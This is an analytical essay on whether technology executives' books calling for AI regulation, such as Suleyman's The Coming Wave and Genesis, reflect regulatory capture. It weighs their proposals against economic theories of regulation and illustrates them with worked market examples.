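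Suleyman still supported regulation. "Regulation is not a nasty, dangerous word," he told CNBC that month, and he described standards bodies as the normal way products come to be trusted. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of 'Rights'* reported that he compared AI developers' responsibility to that of carmakers for defective vehicles, which is closer to liability than to licensing. In 2023 he had compared AI to aircraft, which need approval before they fly. Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident* reported that in the same interview he said of AI leaders' calls for caution, "I don't think it's self-interested," a more comfortable answer than the one he had given Wiblin.

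In his most recent statement, on 23 November 2026, Suleyman wrote on X that he fully supported an OpenAI initiative for greater transparency, according to Sina's *微软AI负责人苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026). His public remarks that autumn focused on disclosure and outside testing rather than licences or open weights. By then Microsoft had signed the July letter against early restrictions on open models. Suleyman may have changed his mind, or he may have kept to subjects on which he and his employer agree.

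### What he asked for and why

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, who headed an AI company at the time, called for licences to build the most sophisticated AI systems and a ban on open-source release of powerful ones. His defenders therefore cannot say that critics invented the request, and Suleyman has never claimed that it was unrelated to his business.

Suleyman's reasons are harder to establish, because these passages are consistent with both a sincere fear of proliferation and a wish for fewer competitors. The taxes and the safety quota favour the first explanation, since he had no need to propose them if he only wanted to limit competition. But he gave up nothing by proposing them in a book, and governments were much less likely to adopt a public dividend from technology companies than a licence, which Altman had already proposed to the Senate. One would need to know what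 Suleyman pressed for in his White House meetings to tell which proposals mattered to him.

The effect of the licensing proposal on rivals depends on details that The Coming Wave leaves to others, above all the threshold at which a licence becomes necessary, who grants it and how the threshold changes as computing gets cheaper. Those details would determine whether the licence burdens only a handful of the world's richest companies or closes the market to almost everyone else.

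## What other technology executives propose in their books

Ng's charge is about large companies in general, so one chief executive's book is weak evidence for it. If executives write about AI's dangers to get licensing rules, other executives' books should contain requests like Suleyman's. Six more books by current or former technology executives allow a rough check.

### The proposals in Genesis

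Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt (2024) divide *Genesis* into eight chapters: Discovery, The Brain, Reality, Politics, Security, Prosperity, Science and Strategy. No chapter is about regulation, and much of the book consists of questions, so readers have to piece together its regulatory programme from scattered passages. In one passage, quoted in DigFin's *Genesis*, a review for people in finance, they ask "Who will decide?" whether to hand authority to AI, and call the question unsolved. In *Book review*, the blog Bayesian Investor found the book's discussion of how AI will affect the future "frustratingly abstract and vague", though clearer on war.

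One idea in the book fits Ng's charge well. *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (Reiss, 2025) describes the book's idea of a supranational body that could license the facilities where companies produce AI, refine datasets and regulate operations. Such a body could stop a company from building a training centre anywhere its authority reached, so its licence would be a higher barrier than the national one Suleyman wants. But the book discusses it as one way hostile states might cooperate, alongside a protocol between the United States and China for jointly managing AI's dangers, so it is more an option the book explores than a rule it campaigns for. Reiss doubts that either would work. He asks how the licensing body would punish violators, and whether a government that wanted AI for repression would get its benefits automatically by joining.

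*Genesis* is more definite about training. According to Balakrishnan (2024), it proposes that regulators require developers to use inclusive training data and open their training methods to public scrutiny. The cost of assembling a broad dataset would be harder on small companies. Public scrutiny would be harder on the incumbents, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat their methods as trade secrets, while a developer that already publishes its data and code would have little left to disclose.

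They also urge scientists to find safeguards that engineers can build into "every AI system". This research goal restricts nobody, but a law requiring such safeguards would be a problem for open-weight developers, because users with the weights can retrain a model until the safeguards stop working.

The authors also propose that AI systems learn different legal, moral and religious rules for each country, and ideally for each user, because they think no culture should dictate to another which morality AI follows, according to The Washington Times (2024). They do not present this as a way to limit competition, but a company selling in 50 countries would need 50 sets of rules, another fixed cost that would burden start-ups most.

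They suggest distributing units of the value that AI models generate, according to *Genesis*, Smith's review for The Times of Israel's blogs. This resembles Suleyman's public dividend, and the most successful AI companies would presumably pay the most.

The remaining proposals are statements of principle. Losey, in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, quotes the authors' wish for a definition of human dignity and their conclusion that people should keep "the power of conscious choice". They also write that the world would be better off with no artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI at least as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work, than with one that did not share human interests. A legislature could not enact that preference as it stands, because someone would have to test whether a system shared human interests, and someone would need the power to forbid it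 if it did not. Together those powers would amount to a very strict licence, but the authors do not propose an institution to exercise them.

In a passage Balakrishnan quotes, they also warn that the owners of AI may gain "totalizing" social, economic, military and political power. Coleman (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, considers this the book's most compelling theme and reports that they fear companies such as OpenAI, Google and Baidu will leave governments "enfeebled". An executive who wanted the public to accept a few licensed suppliers would have little reason to dwell on this danger.

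The authors did have ties to those companies. CSIS's *Book Launch* (2024), an event page from a Washington research institute, lists Mundie as an adviser to OpenAI. Losey recounts that Schmidt introduced Kissinger to Hassabis and Amodei, and that Amodei let Kissinger try a model. Kissinger asked it to design a religion that would spread rapidly, and its detailed answer convinced him of the technology's power. Smith suspects that the authors' interests made the book too optimistic, whereas Ng accuses executives of exaggerating the danger.

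### Mundie's zone of trusted AI

Mundie later made a much more specific proposal, telling Marketplace in February 2025 that governments would need an agreement like the one that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. He wanted a "trust system" that would separate developers who accepted common rules from those who refused, so that governments could use economic pressure to slow the latter down. He thought it would not be enough to examine models and judge them good or bad, as a licensing agency would.

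Thomas Friedman's column *The one danger that should unite the US and China* described the scheme later that year. Every AI-enabled product would contain a "trust adjudicator", software that checks each action before the product carries it out. The adjudicator would apply the written law of the country concerned or, where no law covered the case, widely shared moral beliefs such as honesty and respect for human life. In a small experiment, Mundie and some colleagues had tried to teach a language model such beliefs by training it on 200 fables from two countries, and he called the results promising. The United States and China would design the system through three working groups, on technology, law and diplomacy. They would then tell everyone else that any AI system must comply in order to trade or connect with theirs.

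The plan would not formally require a licence, since no official would have to approve a company in advance, but a developer without the adjudicator would lose access to the world's two largest economies. How much this hurt entrants would depend on who owned the software and who certified it. If the software were free and public, like the protocols that run the internet, a start-up could add it in the same way as an incumbent. If certification took a year and cost millions of dollars, the zone would work much like a licensing regime. Open-weight developers would face a worse problem, because anyone running a model on their own hardware could try to remove the adjudicator. Mundie told Marketplace that he and others had built prototypes of such a system, so he might have a commercial stake in the standard as well as an intellectual one.

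In an interview with Starling Insights, Mundie also recalled that governments and academics came to see AI as a problem of controls and regulation "in part at the urging of the AI companies themselves", which supports part of Ng's account. Because he advises OpenAI, this is useful evidence that companies asked for regulation, though it does not show why. Mundie considers the focus on controls and regulation too narrow. He warned in the same interview that countries that can only ban what they distrust end up isolated, and his episode of the podcast *The Trajectory* is subtitled "Industry First, Regulators Later".

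Schmidt's public comments come closer to Suleyman's argument about access. Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) reports his reaction to the cheap and capable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. He said it created "a problem of proliferation", because almost anyone could now use such a system, including people who are "really, really evil". DeepSeek was the kind of low-cost entrant that Ng expects incumbents to fear, but Schmidt did not ask for a ban in that interview. He complained that AI companies were leaving moral questions to people trying to maximise revenue, and said of the executives at President Trump's inauguration that business should not cross into running the country.

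Kissinger and Schmidt had earlier written *The Age of AI* (2021) with Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It came out a year before ChatGPT, and DigFin later described it as worthy but cautious. Nye (2021), a political scientist, read it mainly as a warning that AI would challenge the primacy of human reason, and thought AI's risks "best addressed sooner rather than later". In a chapter on war, *The Age of AI* concludes that people remain essential to military decisions. Like *Genesis*, the book is mainly about states and ideas. Schmidt had already left his posts at Google when it appeared, and it does not campaign for licensing AI developers.

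### Tools and Weapons and the Washington State law

In *Tools and Weapons* (September 2019), Microsoft president Brad Smith and his colleague Carol Ann Browne argue for regulating facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. Their proposal became law, which seldom happens with executives' proposals. The book also covers privacy, cyberattacks and employment.

Smith had first called for such regulation in July 2018, and set out detailed proposals that December. He worried that the software made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin, and that governments could use it to follow people wherever they went. He also argued that without a law, companies would race to the bottom, because a responsible vendor would lose business to one that sold to anybody. He wanted vendors to let outsiders test their systems, people to review important decisions made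 with the software, and police to get a court order before tracking a particular person in public, except in emergencies.

Washington, Microsoft's home state, enacted a version of these ideas in Senate Bill 6280, which Governor Jay Inslee signed on 31 March 2020. Its main sponsor, Democratic state senator Joe Nguyen, also worked at Microsoft as a program manager. This was legal and fairly ordinary, since Washington's legislators serve part time and many have other jobs, but it gave critics an obvious reason to ask whether the bill was really Microsoft's. Microsoft supported the bill, and Smith publicly welcomed its passage.

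The law covers state and local agencies' use of facial recognition but not private companies' own use. An agency must publish a report on its planned use, test the system in realistic conditions and train its staff. A person must review any decision with serious consequences for someone's life. With a few exceptions, police need a warrant to identify people in real time or track them continuously. Vendors must supply an interface or other technical means for independent testers to check the software's accuracy and look for unfair differences between groups.

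Only that last duty could do much to keep rivals out, and it is mild. Microsoft and Amazon already sold facial recognition through online interfaces, so both could comply cheaply. A small vendor that installed its software directly on police computers might have to build something new, but no vendor needed a permit to enter the market.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington opposed the bill for a different reason. It wanted a moratorium on government use of facial recognition so that the communities most exposed to surveillance could help decide whether agencies should have the technology at all. San Francisco had banned its agencies from using the technology the year before. The ACLU thought a law with safeguards would be worse than a moratorium because it would legitimize the technology and let its use spread.

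Whether this was capture depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the alternative was no law, Microsoft helped impose new duties on its customers and, to a smaller extent, on itself. If the alternative was a moratorium, Microsoft helped keep a market open, which is closer to capture that weakens regulation than to capture that keeps competitors out. Microsoft still gave up part of that market in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when it said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until Congress passed a national law. IBM and Amazon announced their own restrictions the same week.

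The book probably had little to do with the law's passage. Smith had published the detailed proposals about nine months before the book came out, and Microsoft's lobbying in its home state is a more likely cause than a chapter in a bestseller. The case is better evidence of what Microsoft wanted in 2019 than of how books influence legislation. Microsoft then wanted rules on a particular use of AI, which is roughly what Ng recommends. It proposed licensing powerful models in 2023.

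### Hoffman's case against prior permission

Hoffman and Beato frame *Superagency* (2025) as a "techno-humanist compass" and ask whether people can keep control of their own lives as AI spreads. They believe that people can, and that the way to do so is to give many people the technology early. They favour iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing a product in stages, watching how people use it and correcting what goes wrong.

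Hoffman and Beato argue that some faults in a general-purpose tool will appear only after release, because developers testing it in a laboratory cannot predict everything that millions of people will do with it. Wide release, they say, also lets ordinary users learn what AI is good for and influence how it develops, instead of leaving those decisions to a small group of experts. In their view, a rule that requires permission first would make developers prove the safety of something hardly anyone has used. The losses from such a rule would also be hard to see, because nobody can count the benefits of products that never came out. They use the car as a precedent. Americans took up driving when it was very dangerous, and better brakes, roads, seat belts and traffic laws followed as people learned what caused accidents.

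The argument works best for errors that are survivable and easy to correct. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for every user overnight if it starts giving bad medical advice, but it could not undo an epidemic that someone had started with a model's help. People who favour licensing are usually worried about harms like the epidemic, so evidence from cars and chatbots does not fully address their concern.

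Iterative deployment also suits some companies better than others. A firm with hundreds of millions of users learns about faults faster than one with a thousand, and a firm that keeps its weights on its own servers can correct a released model in a way that an open-weight developer cannot. Hoffman was an early backer of OpenAI, sat on its board until March 2023 and was still a Microsoft director when the book came out. His proposal would let anyone enter the market, the opposite of what Ng accuses incumbents of wanting, but it would also let OpenAI and Microsoft release products without waiting for a regulator. An incumbent can therefore have as strong an interest in opposing licences as in asking for them.

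### Clegg on openness and Karp on defence

Nick Clegg was Britain's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015 and worked for Meta from 2018 to 2025, where he became its chief policy decision-maker, according to Thought Economics' *How to Save the Internet*. In his book *How to Save the Internet* (2025), he argues that the global internet is breaking up into national ones. He considers new regulation crucial but thinks national borders online would do great damage, according to Hay Festival's *How to Save the Internet*.

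Clegg's main proposal is an international treaty with two parts. Diane Banks, who thought the book imperfect but underrated, describes them as open flows of data between countries and a mechanism for sharing the ingredients of AI. Clegg believes existing attempts at regulation belong to the world before the internet. He wants a fresh start, which he compares to Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference that designed the post-war monetary system.

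Both parts match Meta's interests. The company constantly moves personal data across borders, and in 2023 Irish regulators fined it €1.2 billion for unlawfully sending Europeans' data to the United States. It had also given away its Llama models while OpenAI and Google were selling access to theirs, so a norm of sharing would have hurt its rivals more. Yet a treaty that made the ingredients of AI easier to obtain would help entrants too. Meta was an incumbent in social media but a challenger in AI models, and challengers often gain from openness. Semafor's *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg* noted that critics saw Clegg as an apologist for the industry because of his charitable view of Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They complained that he wanted too little restraint on large companies, not that he wanted barriers against small ones.

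Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, wanted public money and cooperation more than rules. Palantir sells data-analysis and AI software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. In February 2025 Karp published *The Technological Republic* with Nicholas Zamiska, who also works there. They argue that Silicon Valley has wasted its talent on consumer products and has a duty to help with national defence, including by developing AI weapons. A government that took this advice would buy more of what Palantir sells. The company might well gain an advantage over newcomers as a trusted supplier, but it would do so through contracts rather than a law against competing with it.

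### How the books compare

| Book | Author's firm | Main proposals | Would they restrict entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Coming Wave* (2023) | Suleyman: Inflection AI, later Microsoft | Developer licences, a ban on powerful open-source models, audits, taxes | Yes, directly |
| *Genesis* (2024) | Schmidt: formerly Google. Mundie: formerly Microsoft, adviser to OpenAI | Open training methods, inclusive data, shared wealth; a possible international licensing body | Only the licensing body would do so directly |
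| *The Age of AI* (2021) | Schmidt: formerly Google | Mostly principles, including a human role in military decisions | No |
| *Tools and Weapons* (2019) | Smith: Microsoft | Testing and human review of facial recognition, limits on police use | Slightly, through the cost of testing |
| *Superagency* (2025) | Hoffman: Microsoft director, early OpenAI backer | Early, wide release without prior permission | No |
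| *How to Save the Internet* (2025) | Clegg: formerly Meta | A treaty on data flows and sharing the ingredients of AI | No, it would probably ease entry |
| *The Technological Republic* (2025) | Karp: Palantir | Closer work between software firms and the military | Not by law, though contracts could favour established suppliers |

*The Coming Wave* is the only one of the seven that plainly recommends deciding who may build powerful AI. Executives who write about AI therefore do not always ask for barriers to entry, but seven books are too few to estimate how many technology executives want them. Suppose half of all such books called for licences. A random sample of seven would contain at most one that did about 6 percent of the time, which looks like fairly good evidence against so high a share. But if *Genesis*, a doubtful case, also counts, the sample contains two, and two or fewer would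 occur by chance about 23 percent of the time, which is much weaker evidence.

The sample is also far from random. Schmidt and Kissinger wrote two of the books together, and Hoffman and Suleyman founded a company together. Executives choose whether to write, and publishers prefer famous ones with something striking to say. An executive who wants a favourable clause in a bill can send a lobbyist instead of asking for it in a book that his critics will read. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture, but none of them wrote any of these seven books.

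The books are more useful for testing whether an author's company predicts his proposals. Four of them have an author with past, present or later ties to Microsoft, and their proposals are quite different. Suleyman wants licences, Smith wants rules for one application, Hoffman wants freedom to release, and Mundie wants an international system of trust. The comparison is only a loose one, because the four held different roles at different times. But if Microsoft's interest can explain all four proposals, it could explain almost any proposal, and so it would be little help in predicting which rules an executive will ask for.

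## How economists explain firms that ask to be regulated

Explaining a firm's support for regulation by self-interest is useful only if the explanation predicts which rules the firm will want. Since the early 1970s, economists have built a theory that can do this in simple cases. Given a market and a rule, they can work out which firms gain, which lose, and how much each should be willing to spend on lobbying. Other economists have explained why a firm might ask for regulation, and even profit from it, without any regulatory capture. Ng's charge draws on the first group's work but not the second's.

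### Stigler and Peltzman on who gets regulation

Most economists once assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. In 1971, Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for its benefit. The article has become the standard source for the idea of "regulatory capture," although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

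Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, the one resource that no company has. An industry might want four things from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that weaken substitute products or help complementary ones, and price-fixing. The drawback of money is that a subsidy attracts new firms, which then claim a share. Stigler used this to explain American quotas on imported oil, which cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

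His remark about substitutes applies most directly to open-weight models. He wrote that butter producers want to suppress margarine. A company that sells access to a closed model would similarly benefit from a rule against publishing weights, even if the rule didn't affect competitors that also charge for access.

Stigler argues that voters tolerate such arrangements because learning about them takes more effort than the savings are worth. The oil quotas cost each American about $25 a year, too little to justify studying the refining industry, whereas the refiners had good reason to learn the details and reward helpful politicians.

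In Stigler's theory, small firms have more influence over a regulated industry than they would have in an open market, because politicians count votes as well as money. The largest firms therefore do not always win. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Ng's version, in which giants use the state against start-ups, is a special case of Stigler's theory that also assumes small AI developers are politically weak.

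The evidence in Stigler's article is suggestive at best. In the early 1930s, railways wanted states to limit the weight of the trucks that were taking their business. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where farmers had many trucks, where railways carried freight over long distances and so feared trucks less, and where the roads were good. A state's wish to protect its roads would explain the last result just as well. He also studied when states began to license 11 occupations, and only 9 of the 22 effects he estimated were statistically significant. An essay in ProMarket, a website of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, praises the article but puts overclaiming first among its weaknesses.

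Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explained why regulators also serve groups besides the industry they regulate. In his model, a politician sets an industry's price to win as much support as possible. A price increase that raises profits wins support from the industry but loses support among consumers.

Suppose an industry faces the demand curve P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the quantity sold, and each unit costs 10 to make. A monopolist would charge 55 and earn 2,025. If a politician cuts the price to 54, the monopolist still earns 2,024, while its customers gain 45.5. The cut gives customers some reason to be grateful and the firm almost no reason to fight it. A politician who wants both groups' support will therefore set the price below the one the industry would like best.

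A law can bring real benefits to consumers or small developers even when the largest firms shaped much of its content. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's later view of Stigler, which adds that a rule may be good for public health on balance and still hurt competition. For example, established drug companies can afford the tests for a new medicine far more easily than small ones.

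### Yandle's regulators

Andreessen took his image of bootleggers and Baptists from a 1983 article by Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. In the 1970s Yandle had reviewed proposed federal regulations for a White House council, expecting to teach regulators some economics. Yandle recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them.

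His example was the law that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which is narrower than the national prohibition Andreessen had in mind. The law's two groups of supporters did not have to meet or even like each other, because the Baptists' moral case gave politicians a reason they could state in public.

Yandle's account also includes the regulators, whom people who borrow his image tend to leave out. Regulators have their own interests, and they prefer simple, uniform rules because these leave less room for mistakes, are easier to enforce and seem fair. They once required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, though a single target for the whole plant would have achieved as much at lower cost. An AI regulator would have the same reasons to prefer one form and one set of tests for every developer. These would burden small firms most, so a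 barrier to entry could arise partly because uniform rules are convenient for regulators.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his idea a "perhaps novel but crude theory". When both groups support a law, the theory alone cannot show whether the Baptists would have won it without the bootleggers, a limitation that matters a good deal for AI.

### Raising rivals' costs

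Stigler and Yandle explain why an industry might want rules that keep others out. Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains why a firm might want a rule that also costs the firm itself money. They compared raising a rival's costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rival gives up and then hopes to recover the money. A firm that raises its rival's costs can profit at once, even if the rival stays in business. In one American case that economists often cite, large mechanised coal companies were accused of agreeing to high union wages because the wages would hurt smaller mines more, since those mines used more labour.

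Suppose an incumbent and a rival share the market described above, with P = 100 − Q and a unit cost of 10. Each chooses its output taking the other's as given, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. The incumbent's profit is (100 − q₁ − q₂ − 10) × q₁, where q₁ is its own output and q₂ the rival's, so its best choice is q₁ = (90 − q₂)/2. The same formula applies to the rival with the outputs swapped. Each firm therefore makes 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 30 × 30 = 900. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay, is 1,800. Adding the two profits gives a total surplus of 3,600.

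Now suppose a safety rule adds 3 to each firm's unit cost. Both firms cut output to 29 and earn 841 each, so both have a reason to oppose the rule. But suppose it instead adds 3 to the incumbent's unit cost and 12 to the rival's, perhaps because the incumbent already has a testing department. The rival cuts its output to 23, the price rises to 45, and the incumbent expands to 32. The incumbent then earns more than it did before the rule, despite its higher unit cost.

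| Rule | Price | Incumbent's profit | Rival's profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Adds 3 to both firms' unit costs | 42 | 841 | 841 | 1,682 | 3,364 |
| Adds 3 to the incumbent's cost, 12 to the rival's | 45 | 1,024 | 529 | 1,512.5 | 3,065.5 |
| Licence costing each firm 950; the rival stays out | 55 | 1,075 | 0 | 1,012.5 | 2,087.5 |

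The unequal rule reduces total surplus by 534.5, so it is worth having only if it prevents harm worth more than that. The calculation leaves out this harm, which could be enormous, so a rule that makes the incumbent richer may still benefit the public.

In this market the incumbent gains whenever the rule adds more than twice as much to the rival's unit cost as to its own. The threshold depends on the demand curve and on how the firms compete, but most such models have one. An executive's request for a rule that would burden his own company therefore does not show that he is acting against its interests. A critic who claims the rule would help the company has to show that it would raise rivals' costs by enough to exceed the threshold.

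The incumbent gains 124 from the unequal rule and should be willing to spend up to that much lobbying for it, while the rival loses 371 and should be willing to spend about three times as much to stop it. An existing competitor with money is therefore a serious obstacle to this kind of capture. Capture is easier when the firms that would lose do not exist yet and so cannot hire lobbyists.

### A licence as a fixed cost

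A licence works differently if it costs the same however much the firm sells. Suppose an entrant expects to earn 900 by competing with the incumbent. The government then requires a licence that costs each firm 950 in tests, paperwork and staff. The entrant would lose 50, so it stays out. As a monopolist, the incumbent charges 55, earns 2,025 before paying for the licence, and keeps 1,075 afterwards. That is 175 more than the 900 it would have earned against the entrant with no licence requirement.

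This result holds only within a fairly narrow range. If both firms pay the same, the incumbent wants a licence that costs between 900 and 1,125. At 800, the entrant would still come in, and the incumbent's profit would fall to 100. Above 1,125, the licence would cost the incumbent more than its monopoly was worth. An executive who misjudged the entrant's prospects could badly damage his own firm, because an entrant with rich investors, or with a much cheaper way to train models, could afford a licence that the incumbent had expected to be too expensive.

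The range widens if the incumbent can comply more cheaply, for instance because it already runs most of the required tests. A licence that costs the entrant 950 and the incumbent 100 would leave the incumbent with 1,925. The incumbent may also have paid some of the compliance cost long before. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, discuss such an argument about limits on cotton dust in American textile mills, where large firms stopped asking for changes once they had paid for the equipment. They point out that inertia or public support could equally explain the firms' silence.

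The public does worse under the licence than under the unequal rule. Total surplus falls by 1,512.5, to 2,087.5, and most of the loss is the 950 that the incumbent spends on compliance. If the incumbent instead paid the 950 as a fee that the government could spend on something useful, the loss would be only 562.5. Two licences that keep out the same entrant can have very different costs, depending on how much of the applicant's money goes to compliance rather than to a fee.

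### Why AI may be prone to capture

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, thinks AI companies have unusually good reasons to try this strategy. It reports that the quality-adjusted price of generative models has fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and that technical leadership has moved among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. A firm under that much pressure would gain a lot from a rule that slowed its competitors. The institute also suggests that companies may propose milder laws defensively, because they expect harsher ones if they stay out of the discussion.

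Metcalf makes a longer academic case in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), calling for caution because the field has "enormous potential" for capture. Metcalf accepts that researchers, politicians and the public want safety rules, but worries that powerful organisations will use those rules to enrich themselves unjustly. According to Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Metcalf gives three reasons to expect this in AI: rapid innovation, an imbalance of information between companies and officials, and the concentration of resources in a few firms.

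Rapid innovation forces regulators to write rules for products that do not exist yet, and Dickinson argues that legislators end up guessing where the technology will go. The companies building the next model can guess better, so officials come to depend on them for the facts. A developer that advises on which tests a dangerous model should pass can recommend tests it already runs. Concentration also helps firms pay for lobbying. Stigler noted that when many firms would benefit from a rule, each is tempted to let the others pay for the lobbying, and he expected concentrated industries to have less of this problem.

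These are good reasons to watch the process closely, but they apply to any kind of influence. A company that knows more than its regulator can use that advantage to weaken a rule as easily as to aim it at a competitor. Concentration also leaves the leading AI developers rich enough to fight one another, so a rule that favoured one of them would face well-funded opposition from the others. The theory gives more reason to worry about rules that all the leading firms could tolerate but newcomers could not.

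Metcalf's definition of capture also depends on a judgement about justice. A company that profits from a rule has unjustly enriched itself only if it did not deserve the profit or the rule was bad. So the definition cannot settle a dispute between people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous, as people in this debate usually do.

### Reasons to ask for rules that are not capture

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) shows how a minimum standard can benefit both honest firms and the public when sellers know the quality of their product and buyers do not. Suppose a careful developer's system costs 80 to supply and is worth 100 to a buyer, while a careless developer's costs 30 and is worth 40. If the two are equally common and buyers cannot tell them apart, no buyer will pay more than the average value of 70. Careful developers cannot cover their costs at that price, so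 they leave, and buyers get only the careless product. A standard that excludes careless developers brings the careful ones back, and each sale then produces a combined gain of 20 for buyer and seller instead of 10.

A careful developer in this market would lobby for the standard and profit from it, and the standard would drive its careless rivals out of business. Someone who looked only at who gained would call that capture. Leland found that such standards help most when buyers care a lot about quality, place little value on the low-quality product, and can get better quality at small extra cost. He also warned that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. His model therefore supports both licensing and keeping the licensed firms out of the drafting.

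Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) deals with a different question, whether to control risks through rules set in advance or lawsuits after harm occurs. One argument for lawsuits is that companies usually know more than officials about their own risks and the cost of reducing them. Another is that courts act only when someone comes to harm, whereas a regulator must supervise everybody. The case for rules is stronger when a company might be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, or might escape a lawsuit because the victims are scattered or cannot trace the harm to its source.

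Shavell's point about ability to pay complicates the case against licensing. A start-up with $10 million cannot compensate victims of a $10 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit should deter it much less than it deters Microsoft. By this reasoning, the firms that most need rules in advance are often the small ones, which can least afford to comply. A law that burdens start-ups may therefore reflect a real difference in incentives, which would also give an incumbent a respectable argument for a law it wanted anyway. Requiring start-ups to carry insurance might address the problem at lower cost, if insurers would sell it to them.

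A firm might also ask for regulation mainly to gain protection from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies authorised by the government certify AI developers who volunteer for oversight. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This arrangement could still serve the public if certification prevented more harm than the threat of lawsuits did, but one would have to count the lost chance to sue as a drawback.

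Firms in a dangerous industry also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 accident at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, could devastate the whole sector. A careful company would want binding rules for everyone, since a careless competitor could ruin it. This motive is commercial, but it predicts different behaviour from the wish to keep out competitors. A company worried about the industry's reputation should welcome government funding for small developers' safety tests, whereas a company that wanted to keep out competitors should object, because the subsidy would make it easier for small developers to compete.

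Some rules can benefit both the companies that build general-purpose AI models and those that adapt them for particular uses. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) modelled one company of each kind and found that well-designed rules improved safety and made possible outcomes that both companies preferred. Badly designed minimum requirements could reduce safety, because the model builder did less when the law made the other company responsible. This is a problem for Ng's proposal to regulate applications but not the underlying models. Companies that build applications, such as those he invests in, would have a commercial reason to want duties on model builders too.

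Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that when regulation benefits a firm, this does not prove the firm has captured the regulator. He modelled a regulator that approves products, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. The regulator learns about a drug from trials and must decide when it knows enough. Approving a bad drug would damage its reputation, and so would keeping a good one from desperate patients. Patients press hardest when their disease has no treatment, so the first effective drug tends to be approved quickly. Once it is on sale, the pressure drops and the next company waits longer. Early entrants are therefore protected from competition, although nobody in the model set out to protect them. An agency that licensed AI models could end up protecting early entrants in the same way.

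### What would prove capture

Carpenter later worked with David Moss, a historian and economist at Harvard Business School, on what would count as proof of capture. They define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. By their standard, someone who alleges capture should first give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong, and then show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry deliberately sought the shift and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

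Critics most often skip the third requirement. Stigler recommended inferring a law's purpose from its effects, but Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every policy redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. Showing a motive is not enough either, since nearly every company would like less competition. The standard is so demanding that even American airline regulation, which Carpenter and Moss think comes closest to meeting it, lacks proof that the airlines' actions caused the policy.

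One of Carpenter and Moss's historical examples resembles the argument over the executives' books. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision and would come to share the railroads' views as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested man predicted. Executives' books are the same sort of evidence, but less candid because they are written for the public.

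The R Street Institute takes the opposite view on intent. It grants that many safety advocates are sincere and that companies may share their concerns, but argues that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for favourable laws. This argument is reasonable for a legislator deciding how to vote, who needs to know what a rule will do and can ignore why anyone wants it. But Ng accuses people of creating fear to protect their companies, and that accusation needs evidence of their motives.

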